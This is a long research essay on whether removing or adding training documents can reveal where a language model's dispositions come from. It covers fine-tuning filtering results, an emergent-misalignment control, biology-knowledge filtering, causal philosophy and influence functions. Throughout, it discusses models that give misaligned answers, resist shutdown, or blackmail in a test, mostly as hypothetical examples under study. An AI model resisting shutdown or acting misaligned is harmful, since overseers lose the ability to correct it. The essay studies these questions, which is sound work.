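Specific removal effect of S = T(D without U) − T(D without S)

For most behaviors, this effect was close to zero whichever method had chosen the examples. For instance, removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

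However, the 2,500 examples may not have included all of those 50, because the judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference or hedging. Searching for the phrase, removing the examples that contain it, and retraining would test more directly whether the model learned to say it from those examples.

One training run probably failed to turn the model into an assistant at all, which made the removal of examples look successful. The run left out the examples that the probe had chosen for ethical frameworks, and the model then mentioned such frameworks much less, but it also scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior.

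For the both-sides behavior, Rosser and Lee also removed examples in successive steps. The behavior declined at the same pace whether the judge picked the examples or they were picked at random. In another experiment, they stripped the markers for bold text from the training data, and the model still used bold in as many answers as before.

In the most informative experiment, Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold formatting and validate feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

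Refusal was also the one behavior that removal clearly reduced. To check the cause, Rosser and Lee took the quarter of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only data. Refusal returned and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. The removal result shows that refusal depended partly on these examples, and adding them back shows that they can produce it in a model otherwise trained only on code. But a quarter of the sample is more than 6,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show which of them brought refusal back. Separately, Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, reported that the company Goodfire had traced part of a drop in refusals to preference-training examples that favored complying with harmful requests.

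### Checking that the methods can work

When removal has no effect, the method may have picked the wrong examples. Rosser and Lee tested for this with a positive control, where they already knew the source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible. A perfect method would have picked all the financial advice and nothing else.

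| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Financial examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72 |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Comparison of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00 |

The judge and the probe succeeded here, so their failures on the seven behaviors do not come from a general inability to find the text responsible for a behavior. EK-FAC hardly beat random removal, even though it removed more of the financial advice than the comparison of internal activity did. Perhaps some financial examples matter more than others, or the difference is partly due to chance variation in training.

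The control is much easier than the problem it is meant to check. Half of the mixture was harmful, the harmful half was all on one subject, and the methods could remove half of the data. A method could pass this test and still miss 50 important examples among 25,000. The control therefore makes it less likely that the methods failed in general, but it doesn't show that they found the right examples for any particular behavior.

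### Teaching a trait and eliciting one

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behavior through so many examples, each contributing so little, that removing a quarter of them changes little. Alternatively, the midtrained model may already have had the behavior as part of an assistant-like character. Fine-tuning would then only elicit the behavior, by getting the model to play that character reliably. On this view, coding problems with no political content could bring out a liberal lean, because answering them also shifts the model into the role of an assistant.

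The coding-only result fits the second explanation well but doesn't exclude the first, since coding answers might contain faint traces of the same habits. The natural next step is to look for the behavior in the model before fine-tuning, but a midtrained model often strays from the question. It gave a usable, assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee's training and 98% for the published fine-tuned model. A low score for presenting both sides could therefore just mean that the model didn't answer the question.

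Rosser and Lee tried to get around this by starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which it often used on its own, and separately by comparing only usable answers. These adjustments moved the midtrained model toward the fine-tuned one and closed the gap entirely for some behaviors, but a clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal.

In another check, they cut off the published model's responses just before the behavior appeared and had both that model and the midtrained model continue them. Most of the behaviors also appeared in the midtrained model's continuations. Fine-tuning seemed to have taught validating feelings and refusal. But removing documents worked for refusal and not for validating feelings, so fine-tuning can teach a behavior that filtering doesn't remove.

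If fine-tuning only elicited a behavior, the behavior came from an earlier stage of training. Olmo's midtraining data already contains reasoning traces and instruction-following examples, some from a collection that Olmo's developers reused for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated parts of the experiment starting from a version of Olmo that had finished pretraining but not midtraining. This version needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviors. Removing documents reduced the behaviors somewhat more than before, especially validating feelings, although models that scored lower on a behavior often scored lower as assistants too. Training on coding problems alone also reproduced less of the full effect. Midtraining had probably supplied some of what fine-tuning later elicited.

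### Objections to the fine-tuning result

Commenters on the post raised several objections, including one about its scope, and the team agreed that the work is not relevant to pretraining. The team removed data only from a sample of 25,000 fine-tuning examples, after the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if political writing, or expressions of sympathy, were removed from the pretraining data. Removing data from a full-scale fine-tuning run might also have different effects, because the team used a small sample and trained only a small set of weights.

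Another reader challenged the result on bold text after a quick replication, in which removing bold from the right part of the data did help. The midtrained model in the replication used bold in 69% of its answers, whereas the original experiment had found 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after it. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication could be off in subtle ways. Still, if the midtrained model already used bold that often, fine-tuning added less of it, so filtering could prevent less.

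A third comment proposed combining the two explanations. Features that call up a particular character might be spread across the whole dataset in ways no reader would recognize, so a filter could never remove them all. In earlier experiments on what the commenter called phantom transfer, a trait had persisted after researchers removed every example that seemed likely to carry it. A member of Rosser and Lee's team suspected instead that those examples carried a slight bias that a real expert could spot. A better judge might make filtering work if the team member was right, but not if the commenter was. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

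The difficulty also arises with Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works "surprisingly poorly" and considers seven possible reasons. It examines negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test, all of which appeared in a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning.

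### Removal tests on knowledge

Removal is more effective when the target is specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Tice and colleagues later reused the unfiltered model's pretraining as their own baseline. The stronger of two filters removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.

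When the test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about those topics. EleutherAI's companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that scores rose in every model but that the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps. This suggests that the filter kept the models from learning the knowledge and didn't merely hide it.

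The two filters removed similar shares of the same web corpus, and the models were the same size, but the results were very different. One filter reduced accuracy on the test of specialized knowledge to chance, while the other lowered the misalignment rate by about a third. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast fits a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas behavioral tendencies, which they call propensities, don't require precise knowledge. For example, a model could infer from almost any novel that lying may help someone avoid punishment, but it can't infer from general reading which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air.

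Filtering can even backfire on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The earlier researchers suspected that a model must understand harmful behavior to avoid it. This doesn't seem to apply to dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the filtered models learned to refuse questions on the removed subject better than an unfiltered model did.

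Removing knowledge leaves related abilities in place. The filtered models lacked the biology facts, but they could still read and answer questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer.

A single fact can depend on more text than a researcher would expect. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a city and its country, accuracy fell in both of the Olmo 2 models they tested, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Those documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data in the part of training they reran. Replacing every document that mentioned either half prevented the learning completely, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on facts outside the target group hardly changed.

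The second intervention was complete, unlike the first, but much less precise. Either the documents that mentioned only one half of a fact must have helped the model learn it, or earlier data must have prepared the model to learn it. Nadkarni and colleagues mention that chains of documents may have linked the two names indirectly. When they moved relevant documents earlier in training, the models learned more of the target facts earlier. This raised the larger model's accuracy on one set of school science questions from 12% to 59%. Removing relevant documents lowered its accuracy from 81% to 51% on science questions it had already learned. Relevant text could therefore promote learning without being responsible for all of it.

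### How to read a drop, a partial drop and no drop

If a trait disappears after a removal, it depended on something in the removed text, given the rest of the model's training. A large removal, such as a filter that takes out nearly half of the data, can establish this dependence while revealing little about which documents mattered. The drop should also be specific to the trait. Nadkarni and colleagues checked facts they had not targeted, and Rosser and Lee compared their results with random removal. The run in which the model stopped mentioning ethical frameworks shows why such checks matter, since a model that no longer acts as an assistant will lose many traits at once.

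A partial drop is harder to interpret. The simplest reading is that the removed text contributed some of the trait and other text contributed the rest. But the filter may have missed relevant documents, in which case a better filter would produce a larger drop. The test itself can also keep the score from falling further. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of four answers gave 46% accuracy, so a model with no knowledge could seem to retain some. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added the version that scores each answer separately. The misalignment scenarios have a similar problem, because a model that doesn't understand them scores 50%. A fall from 45% to 31% is good evidence that the trait depends to some extent on text about AI, but it doesn't show that a third of the trait came from that text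 and two thirds from elsewhere.

When removing documents changes nothing, the experimenters may have removed the wrong ones, removed too few, or tested too few models to detect a small change. A positive control makes it less likely that they removed the wrong documents. Even if they removed the right ones, the remaining text may have been enough to produce the trait, or the model may already have had it before the training stage that used the documents. Suppose a developer deletes every story about rogue AI from the fine-tuning data and the model resists shutdown as often as before. Those copies of the stories were not needed at that stage, but the model could still have learned to resist shutdown from the same stories in pretraining.

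## Why neither test identifies the source in a natural training run

Suppose a web corpus contains both fiction about AI villains (A) and stories about people who resist dismissal (H), such as a clerk who keeps coming to work after his employer fires him. Either kind of text could teach a model to resist shutdown. If a model trained on this corpus does resist shutdown, insertion and removal tests can give the same result whether A, H or both are responsible.

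### Three worlds

Measure both kinds of text in units of, say, a million tokens. To keep things simple, suppose that a model either has the trait or lacks it, that amounts of A and H don't add together, and that every run on the same corpus ends the same way. Now consider three worlds:

- In World 1, 100 units of either kind are enough to produce the trait. The corpus holds 200 units of A and 300 of H.
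- In World 2, the model needs at least 100 units of each kind. The corpus is the same as in World 1.
- In World 3, 100 units of either kind are enough, but the corpus holds only 20 units of A, along with 300 of H. H therefore produced the trait.

The table shows whether the finished model resists shutdown.

| Training corpus | World 1: either is enough | World 2: needs both | World 3: either is enough, but little A |
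|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and H removed | No | No | No |
| A and H removed, 200 units of A added | Yes | No | Yes |
| H removed, 200 units of A added | Yes | No | Yes |
| A removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| H removed | Yes | No | No |

Adding villain fiction (A) to a corpus stripped of both kinds produces the trait in Worlds 1 and 3, which correctly shows that villain fiction can have this effect. But in World 3 the result is misleading evidence about the natural run, because the natural corpus had too little villain fiction to produce the trait.

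A team that removes only H before adding A ends up with the same models, but the comparison with the last row is even more misleading. In World 1, the measured effect of adding A is zero, because the 200 units of A still in the corpus already make the model resist shutdown. In World 3, the model resists shutdown only after the team adds A, so the measured effect is total even though villain fiction had played no part in that world.

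Removing A leaves the trait in place in Worlds 1 and 3. That result gives a fairly accurate picture of what happened in World 3, but it is misleading in World 1, where the corpus held twice as much villain fiction as the trait requires. Removing only H in World 1 is misleading for the same reason. A team that tried each filter separately might conclude that neither kind of text matters, although removing both would eliminate the trait.

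World 2 can lead to the opposite mistake. Adding A to the stripped corpus does nothing, so villain fiction looks harmless, but removing either A or H eliminates the trait. If two teams each filter out one source and attribute the whole trait to it, their attributions will add up to 200%.

### What it takes to be the cause

An event can cause an outcome without being necessary or sufficient for it. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also depended on flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

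A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is whatever must accompany A to produce P, and Y is all the other ways of getting P. In World 1, A is at least 100 units of villain fiction, X is the rest of what a model needs to learn the trait (a grasp of English, a suitable training method), and Y is at least 100 units of H with the same background.

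An INUS condition is only a candidate cause. Mackie argued that when people say A caused P, they often also claim that A was present, that X was present, and that no separate sufficient condition was present. In World 3, H meets all these requirements, but villain fiction does not, because the corpus held only 20 units of it. In World 2, both kinds of text meet them. In World 1, each fails the last requirement because the other was present in sufficient quantity, so on this analysis neither is the cause.

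An insertion test can show that A is at least an INUS condition. It can't show whether the natural corpus contained enough A to produce the disposition, or whether it also contained enough of something else that could produce it. In Mackie's example of a house fire, the experts settle such questions partly by tracing the fire's course through the house.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, treat redundancy differently. In one example, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn the forest down, as in World 1, and in the other, the fire requires both, as in World 2. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both versions. Roughly, they ask whether the fire would depend on the first match if something else were different, such as the second arsonist staying at home. They allow only changes that preserve the process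 leading from the first match to the fire.

When the definition is applied to text, A is a cause in World 1 because the trait depends on A once H is removed. A is not a cause in World 3, because without H the trait is absent with or without those 20 units.

The two accounts agree about Worlds 2 and 3 but disagree about World 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis thought that cases like World 1, in which two processes both run to completion, don't elicit clear judgments. So a researcher could know everything about World 1 and still have no agreed answer to whether A or H was the source, and more experiments wouldn't help. Reporting that the corpus held enough of each would be more useful.

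### When one text gets there first

When either of two events would have been enough to cause an effect, timing can show which one did. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the empty space a moment later. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but hardly anyone would say that Billy broke it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one potential cause produces the effect before another can.

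Lewis's 1973 theory defined a cause as something linked to its effect by a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. The theory fails in this case because, even when Suzy's rock is halfway to the bottle, the shattering doesn't depend on it, since Billy's rock is on its way and would break the bottle anyway. A removal test also checks for dependence, so it fails in the same way.

Suppose that in World 1 the model trains on all the villain fiction first and already resists shutdown before it trains on any stories about a dismissed clerk. Most people would then call A the source and H a backup. But the results in the table could all be the same, because it shows only which finished models have the trait.

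*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) describes how Halpern and Pearl distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Saved copies of a model from different points in training could play a similar role. If a copy saved before the first H story already resists shutdown, H can't have given it that resistance.

Identifying the source by which cause came first works less well for training than for bottles. A bottle stays broken, but a model can lose a trait it has acquired, so later text might be what maintains the trait. And in a shuffled corpus, the model sees both A and H from the start of training, so neither comes first.

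### Predicting an effect and explaining one

Insertion and removal tests measure the effects of a chosen cause, whereas identifying a disposition's source means finding the cause of an observed effect. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill, who warned in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study than the causes of effects. The statistician Paul Holland made a similar distinction in 1986. The 2013 paper argues that finding the causes of effects is considerably harder, and that people have largely ignored Mill's warning.

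A lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor shows why. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that the drug had given them diabetes. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains that the women had to establish both the general claim that Lipitor can cause diabetes and the specific claim that it caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It found that the women had not established the general claim for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, though it was willing to consider it for 80. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it held that the plaintiffs couldn't establish the specific claim.

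Dawid and Musio imagine a patient, Juanita, at two moments. Before taking Lipitor, she needs to know how likely she is to develop diabetes if she takes it and if she doesn't. Good trials can estimate both probabilities. Years later, she has taken the drug and has diabetes, and she asks whether the drug caused it. She now knows that both events happened but is uncertain how they are related.

The person with the shutdown-resistant model is in Juanita's later position. They know that the corpus contained villain fiction and that the model resists shutdown. To find out whether the fiction caused the resistance, they have to choose a hypothetical run to compare with the actual one. Dawid and Musio point out that Juanita might compare her 80 milligrams with 40 or with nothing, or her three years on the drug with two. These are different questions and can have different answers.

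Training has one large advantage over medicine. A developer with enough money can rerun training without the fiction and observe the result, whereas we can only imagine Juanita's life without the drug. Redundancy is still a problem, and so is deciding what the alternative run should contain.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined two probabilities for causal claims about single cases. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

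PN = P(no outcome if the cause were absent | cause and outcome both occurred)

PS = P(outcome if the cause were present | neither occurred)

An ordinary experiment doesn't measure these directly. It measures how often the outcome occurs with the cause, p₁, and without it, p₀. Tian and Pearl worked out what those two rates imply when nothing else affects both who gets the cause and who has the outcome, as in a randomized trial:

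max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If the cause never prevents the outcome in anyone, PN and PS equal their lower bounds exactly.

In the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, we can treat each test question as a patient, text about AI in the corpus as the cause, and a misaligned answer as the outcome. Then p₁ is 0.45 and p₀ is 0.31. If the text never prevents a misaligned answer, PN is 0.14/0.45, or 0.31, and PS is 0.14/0.69, or 0.20. Without that assumption, PN is between 0.31 and 1, and PS is between 0.20 and 0.65.

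For every 100 questions, the unfiltered model gives a misaligned answer to 45 and the filtered model to 31. If the text never prevents misaligned answers, the 31 must all be among the 45. Filtering then fixes 14 of the 45, so PN is 14/45. At the other extreme, the two models give misaligned answers to entirely different questions. Filtering then fixes all 45 but causes misaligned answers to 31 others, so PN is 1. Both cases produce the same rates of 45% and 31%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that these bounds are tight, so nobody can narrow them without knowing or assuming more about how the cause works.

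The assumption that the text never prevents misalignment is hard to defend. Text about AI includes advice on how AI systems ought to behave, and training on text about deception may make a model better at recognizing and avoiding it. The text probably caused misaligned answers to some questions and prevented them on others, in which case PN is above 0.31, but the two rates aren't enough to determine how far above.

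Courts have often accepted that an exposure more probably than not caused an illness if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this standard is conservative. If p₁ is more than twice p₀ and nothing confounds the comparison, PN must be above one half. Text about AI raised the misalignment rate by a factor of 1.45 on the questions written from articles and 1.8 on the textbook questions. Neither increase would meet the courts' standard, but that doesn't show that PN is below one half.

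Using test questions as the units is artificial. The same questions went to both models, so anyone with the individual answers could count how many changed instead of calculating bounds. But that count would mix the effect of the filter with chance differences between two training runs. A whole run is the better unit for studying the source of a trait in a particular model. If 8 of 10 runs with villain fiction produced a resistant model, and 4 of 10 runs without it did, then PN for a resistant model from the first group would lie between 0.5 and 0.75. No one has published enough pretraining runs on altered corpora to do this calculation for a disposition.

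Even a precise estimate of PN would not detect redundancy, because PN measures only how likely the outcome is to have disappeared without a given cause. In World 1, PN is zero for both A and H.

### How an experimental run differs from a natural one

The worlds above leave out much of what makes training hard to study. The most familiar difficulties are that the added documents are unnatural in amount and style. An insertion test often uses far more documents of the relevant kind than a natural corpus may contain, like testing 80 milligrams of Lipitor to learn the effect of 10. World 3 is the simplest case of this difference in amount.

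The late additions by Tice and colleagues showed that the order of exposure also matters. In a natural corpus, rogue-AI stories are scattered throughout pretraining, and trillions of later tokens can dilute them. An experimenter who saves money by adding documents to a nearly finished model measures their effect when little later text remains to dilute them.

The result of a removal test depends heavily on what replaces the removed text. Tice and colleagues stretched 453.5 billion tokens of retained pretraining text to 500 billion by repeating documents, which increased the amount of each kind of retained text by about 10% on average. Suppose a corpus has 200 units of A and 95 of H, and 100 units of either are enough to make a model resist shutdown. Only A reaches the threshold, so A is the source of the resistance. If researchers remove A and fill the gap in the same way, H rises to about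 105 units. If repeated text counts as much as new text, the model still resists shutdown, and the test wrongly suggests that A was not the source.

Removing A without replacing it shortens the run, and replacing it with new documents adds text with its own effects, so neither option is neutral. As with Juanita's dose, "without A" has to mean "with something else instead", and experimenters should state what that was.

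The removed text also fits more than one description. A filter for villain fiction removes stories about machines, but the same stories are about servants who turn on their masters, characters who hide their plans, and the fear of being switched off. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can be described as a murderous machine or as a crew member who pleads with a colleague not to end his service. If removing such stories weakens the trait, the experiment alone doesn't show which of their features mattered. The choice of description matters when someone applies the result to a different corpus.

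Halpern and Pearl accept a general version of this point. Under their definition, a causal claim is true or false only relative to a model of the situation, and the modeler chooses the variables. They regard this as an advantage because it directs debate to the proper question of which model describes the situation better. For training data, that debate is mostly about how to divide the corpus.

Finally, random factors vary from run to run. Ilyas and Engstrom's proposal to fix the random seed reduces this problem, but once documents are missing, the same seed may shuffle the remaining ones into a different order. Dawid and Musio argue that deciding what to hold constant between the real and imagined cases takes judgment, and that no answer suits every purpose. Someone studying a particular model might keep the order of the remaining documents, while someone studying the corpus would have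 reason to vary it.

### Why passing both tests is still not enough

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar pair of tests for decades. To learn what a group of neurons does, they stimulate it and see whether a behavior appears, then silence or destroy it and see whether the behavior disappears. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss proposed reserving the term "command neuron" for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient to start a given behavior.

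In 2018, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued that biologists misuse the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) gives one of their examples. Biologists often describe a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for the retina, but a retina needs other genes too, so *eyeless* isn't strictly sufficient. The Yoshiharas also thought that applying the strict standard does harm, because it excludes from the list of command neurons the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians. They suggested the phrase "indispensable and inducing" instead.

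Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and that everyone in the field understands this. They seem right about the vocabulary. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, Grace Lindsay makes the more useful point that sufficiency always depends on conditions, which experimenters rarely know in full.

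Anderson and Sternberg also concede that a population of cells can pass both tests even if no single cell would, and this limitation matters more for training data than the choice of words. A geneticist adds and removes the same gene, but a neuroscientist usually stimulates and silences a population of cells. One subset might produce the behavior when stimulated, while the animal normally needs a different one.

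"Text about AI" is a population in this sense. Suppose adding villain stories makes one model resist shutdown, and filtering out all text about AI makes another resist less. The villain stories might have caused the first result, while the second came from removing technical articles that taught the model that people switch off systems like it. Text about AI would then pass both tests even if the villain stories already in the natural training data had contributed nothing. The two pretraining results from Tice and colleagues don't rule this out, because the documents they added and the ones they filtered out had little in common beyond their subject.

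Those technical articles would be playing what biologists call a permissive role. Anderson and Sternberg compare it to fuel in a car, which can't move without fuel but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder changes the speed. Cutting off either one stops the car, so an experimenter can't distinguish the two roles by removal, but can by adding more of the same thing.

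Compensation is another problem, because other circuits may take over during the days or weeks an animal can take to recover from brain surgery. Anderson and Sternberg cite studies in which briefly silencing a structure changed a behavior but destroying the structure did not. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, which can be sufficient to bring back a memory even though several studies had found it unnecessary for recall.

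A model trained from scratch on a filtered corpus can compensate for the missing text throughout training. If villain fiction is missing, the model may learn from H what it would otherwise have learned from A. If the disposition still appears, then other text can produce it, but this doesn't show which text produced it when both were present.

### Experiments that would narrow the gap

Four of the corpora in the table are enough to separate the three worlds: the one as collected, the one without A, the one without H, and the one without either. None of them contains added documents, so unnatural style and amount don't arise. When the trait is a matter of degree, a single number summarizes the pattern:

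Interaction = T(D) − T(D without A) − T(D without H) + T(D without A and H)

If the trait is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction is −1 in World 1, where either text alone produces the trait, +1 in World 2, where both are needed, and 0 in World 3, where A has no effect. In real data, a negative interaction would suggest redundancy and a positive one would suggest joint dependence. But either result could also arise because the score has little room to change near the top or bottom of its range.

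Measuring the interaction takes four times as many runs as measuring a simple difference with the same precision. The interaction combines four noisy scores instead of two, so it requires twice as many corpora and twice as many seeds for each. Each extra kind of text doubles the number of corpora again, so five candidates would require 32. At the roughly 20,000 H100-hours that Tice and colleagues spent on a run, one run on each corpus would take 640,000 hours. Smaller models would need less compute, but some effects of added documents have appeared only in larger ones.

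Removal followed by add-back helps with the problem of description. Experimenters remove all text about AI, confirm that the trait weakens, and then add back the technical articles, the news, and the villain fiction separately, each in its original amount. Whichever kind restores the trait is a much better candidate for the source than "text about AI". Rosser and Lee did something like this for refusal in fine-tuning, though with a very large block of examples. If no kind restores the trait alone but all of them together do, the trait may have needed several at once, as in World 2.

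Add-back also solves the problem of style. A team that has run a filter already has natural documents on the subject, in their original proportions, and can put those back instead of generating new ones with a language model.

In a dose series, the experimenter removes A and H from the corpus, then adds A back at several levels, such as 10%, 50%, 100% and 500% of its natural amount. In World 1 the trait appears at 50%, because half of the original 200 units is enough. In World 3 the natural amount is only 20 units, so the trait doesn't appear until 500%. Testing only the largest dose would give a positive result in both worlds, but at 100% the trait appears only in World 1.

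Adding and removing text in the same experiment addresses the separate question of whether synthetic documents work by the same route as natural ones. One team could train models on the original corpus and on a filtered one, each with and without the same synthetic villain stories. If the stories have a large effect only in the filtered corpus, they probably substitute for something the filter removed. If they have an effect only in the original corpus, they probably depend on something the filter removed.

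These designs test only the kinds of text that someone thought of. Removing A and H together gives a partial check on this. If the trait survives, either the filters missed something or a third kind of text can also produce it. But if the trait disappears, an unlisted kind of text may still have been needed alongside A or H, like the flammable material in Mackie's house fire example.

### When the effect of a change is all one needs

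A developer might reply that none of this matters for choosing training data. The developer wants to know what will happen if the company filters out villain fiction or adds a billion tokens about well-behaved AI, and a good experiment shows this directly. Anyone could add aligned documents, as Tice and colleagues did, without knowing where the original misalignment came from. Dawid and Musio lend this reply some support by arguing that a decision like Juanita's first one requires only a comparison of likely outcomes, not claims about what would otherwise have happened in an individual case.

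The reply is right about choices between corpora that someone has tested. In World 1, filtering out A alone achieves nothing, so a developer who learns this can save the money, regardless of whether A counts as the source. But people who blame a genre of fiction for a particular model's behavior are making a claim about the source of that behavior, which needs a different kind of evidence.

The reply is weaker when the developer faces untested options. In World 1, testing each filter alone would lead a developer to reject both, although using them together would eliminate the trait. The developer could discover this by testing the two filters together.

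Corpora also change. A developer in World 3 finds that removing H gets rid of shutdown resistance, and so filters H out of every later corpus. Over the next few years people publish more stories about dangerous AI, and A grows from 20 units to 120. The filter still removes all of H, but the new model resists shutdown. The original test measured the filter's effect correctly, but the developer could have learned that the filter might stop working only by running a dose series on A.

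## How data attribution works backward from a finished model

Data attribution starts with something that a finished model did, such as refusing to consent to a shutdown, and ranks the training documents by how much each contributed. Documents that nobody suspected can rank highest, whereas insertion and removal tests start with a body of text that someone already suspects.

The direct way to make such a list is to retrain the model once for each document, leaving that document out. For a corpus of a billion documents, this would take a billion training runs, so attribution methods estimate the results instead.

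### Deriving an influence score

The classic estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) sets out the derivation and applies the method to language models.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents, and we then give the loss on one document, z, a little extra weight, ε, in that average. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z.

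The derivation uses three quantities:

- g_z, the gradient of the loss on z, which gives how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases
- H, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move
- g_f, the gradient of the behavior score f, for instance how fast the log-probability of the refusal rises as each parameter increases

At the lowest point, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight on z adds ε g_z to it, so the parameters must move until the total is zero again. Moving them by a small amount δ changes the gradient of the average loss by Hδ. Therefore:

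Hδ + ε g_z = 0, so δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z

The behavior changes by its own gradient times this movement:

Change in f ≈ g_f · δ = ε × (−g_f · H⁻¹ g_z)

The part in brackets is the influence of z on f. It is large and positive when moving the parameters to fit z better also makes the behavior more likely. The inverse Hessian shrinks any movement that would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the corpus.

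The calculation takes much less compute than retraining because g_f · H⁻¹ doesn't depend on the document. Researchers compute it once for each behavior and then multiply it by each document's gradient.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and resists shutdown 10θ percent of the time. It is trained on four documents, and its loss on each is ½(θ − x)², where x is the value of θ that fits that document best. The four values of x are 0, 0, 2 and 6. The average loss is lowest when θ equals their mean. Training therefore sets θ to 2, and the model resists shutdown 20 percent of the time.

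For the document with x = 6, the loss gradient is 2 − 6 = −4. The curvature H is 1, and the gradient of the behavior is 10, so the influence is −10 × 1 × (−4) = 40. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/4, which predicts a fall of 10 points, from 20% to 10%. Retraining on the other three documents gives θ = 2/3, a rate of 6.7%. The estimate is off because removing a quarter of the corpus is a large change. With 4,000 documents in the same proportions, the estimate for removing one of them would be off by about one part in 4,000.

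### An estimate for a small change

Real neural networks break two assumptions in this derivation. Many parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects influence estimates. They deleted single examples from the training data of several small networks, retrained the networks, and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the estimates.

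For one network that classified handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, and a rank correlation of 0.01. When retraining started from the finished model's parameters, the correlation was only 0.22. But the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with a third quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, they adjusted the finished model to do worse on the deleted example, while penalizing changes to its other predictions and large changes to its parameters.

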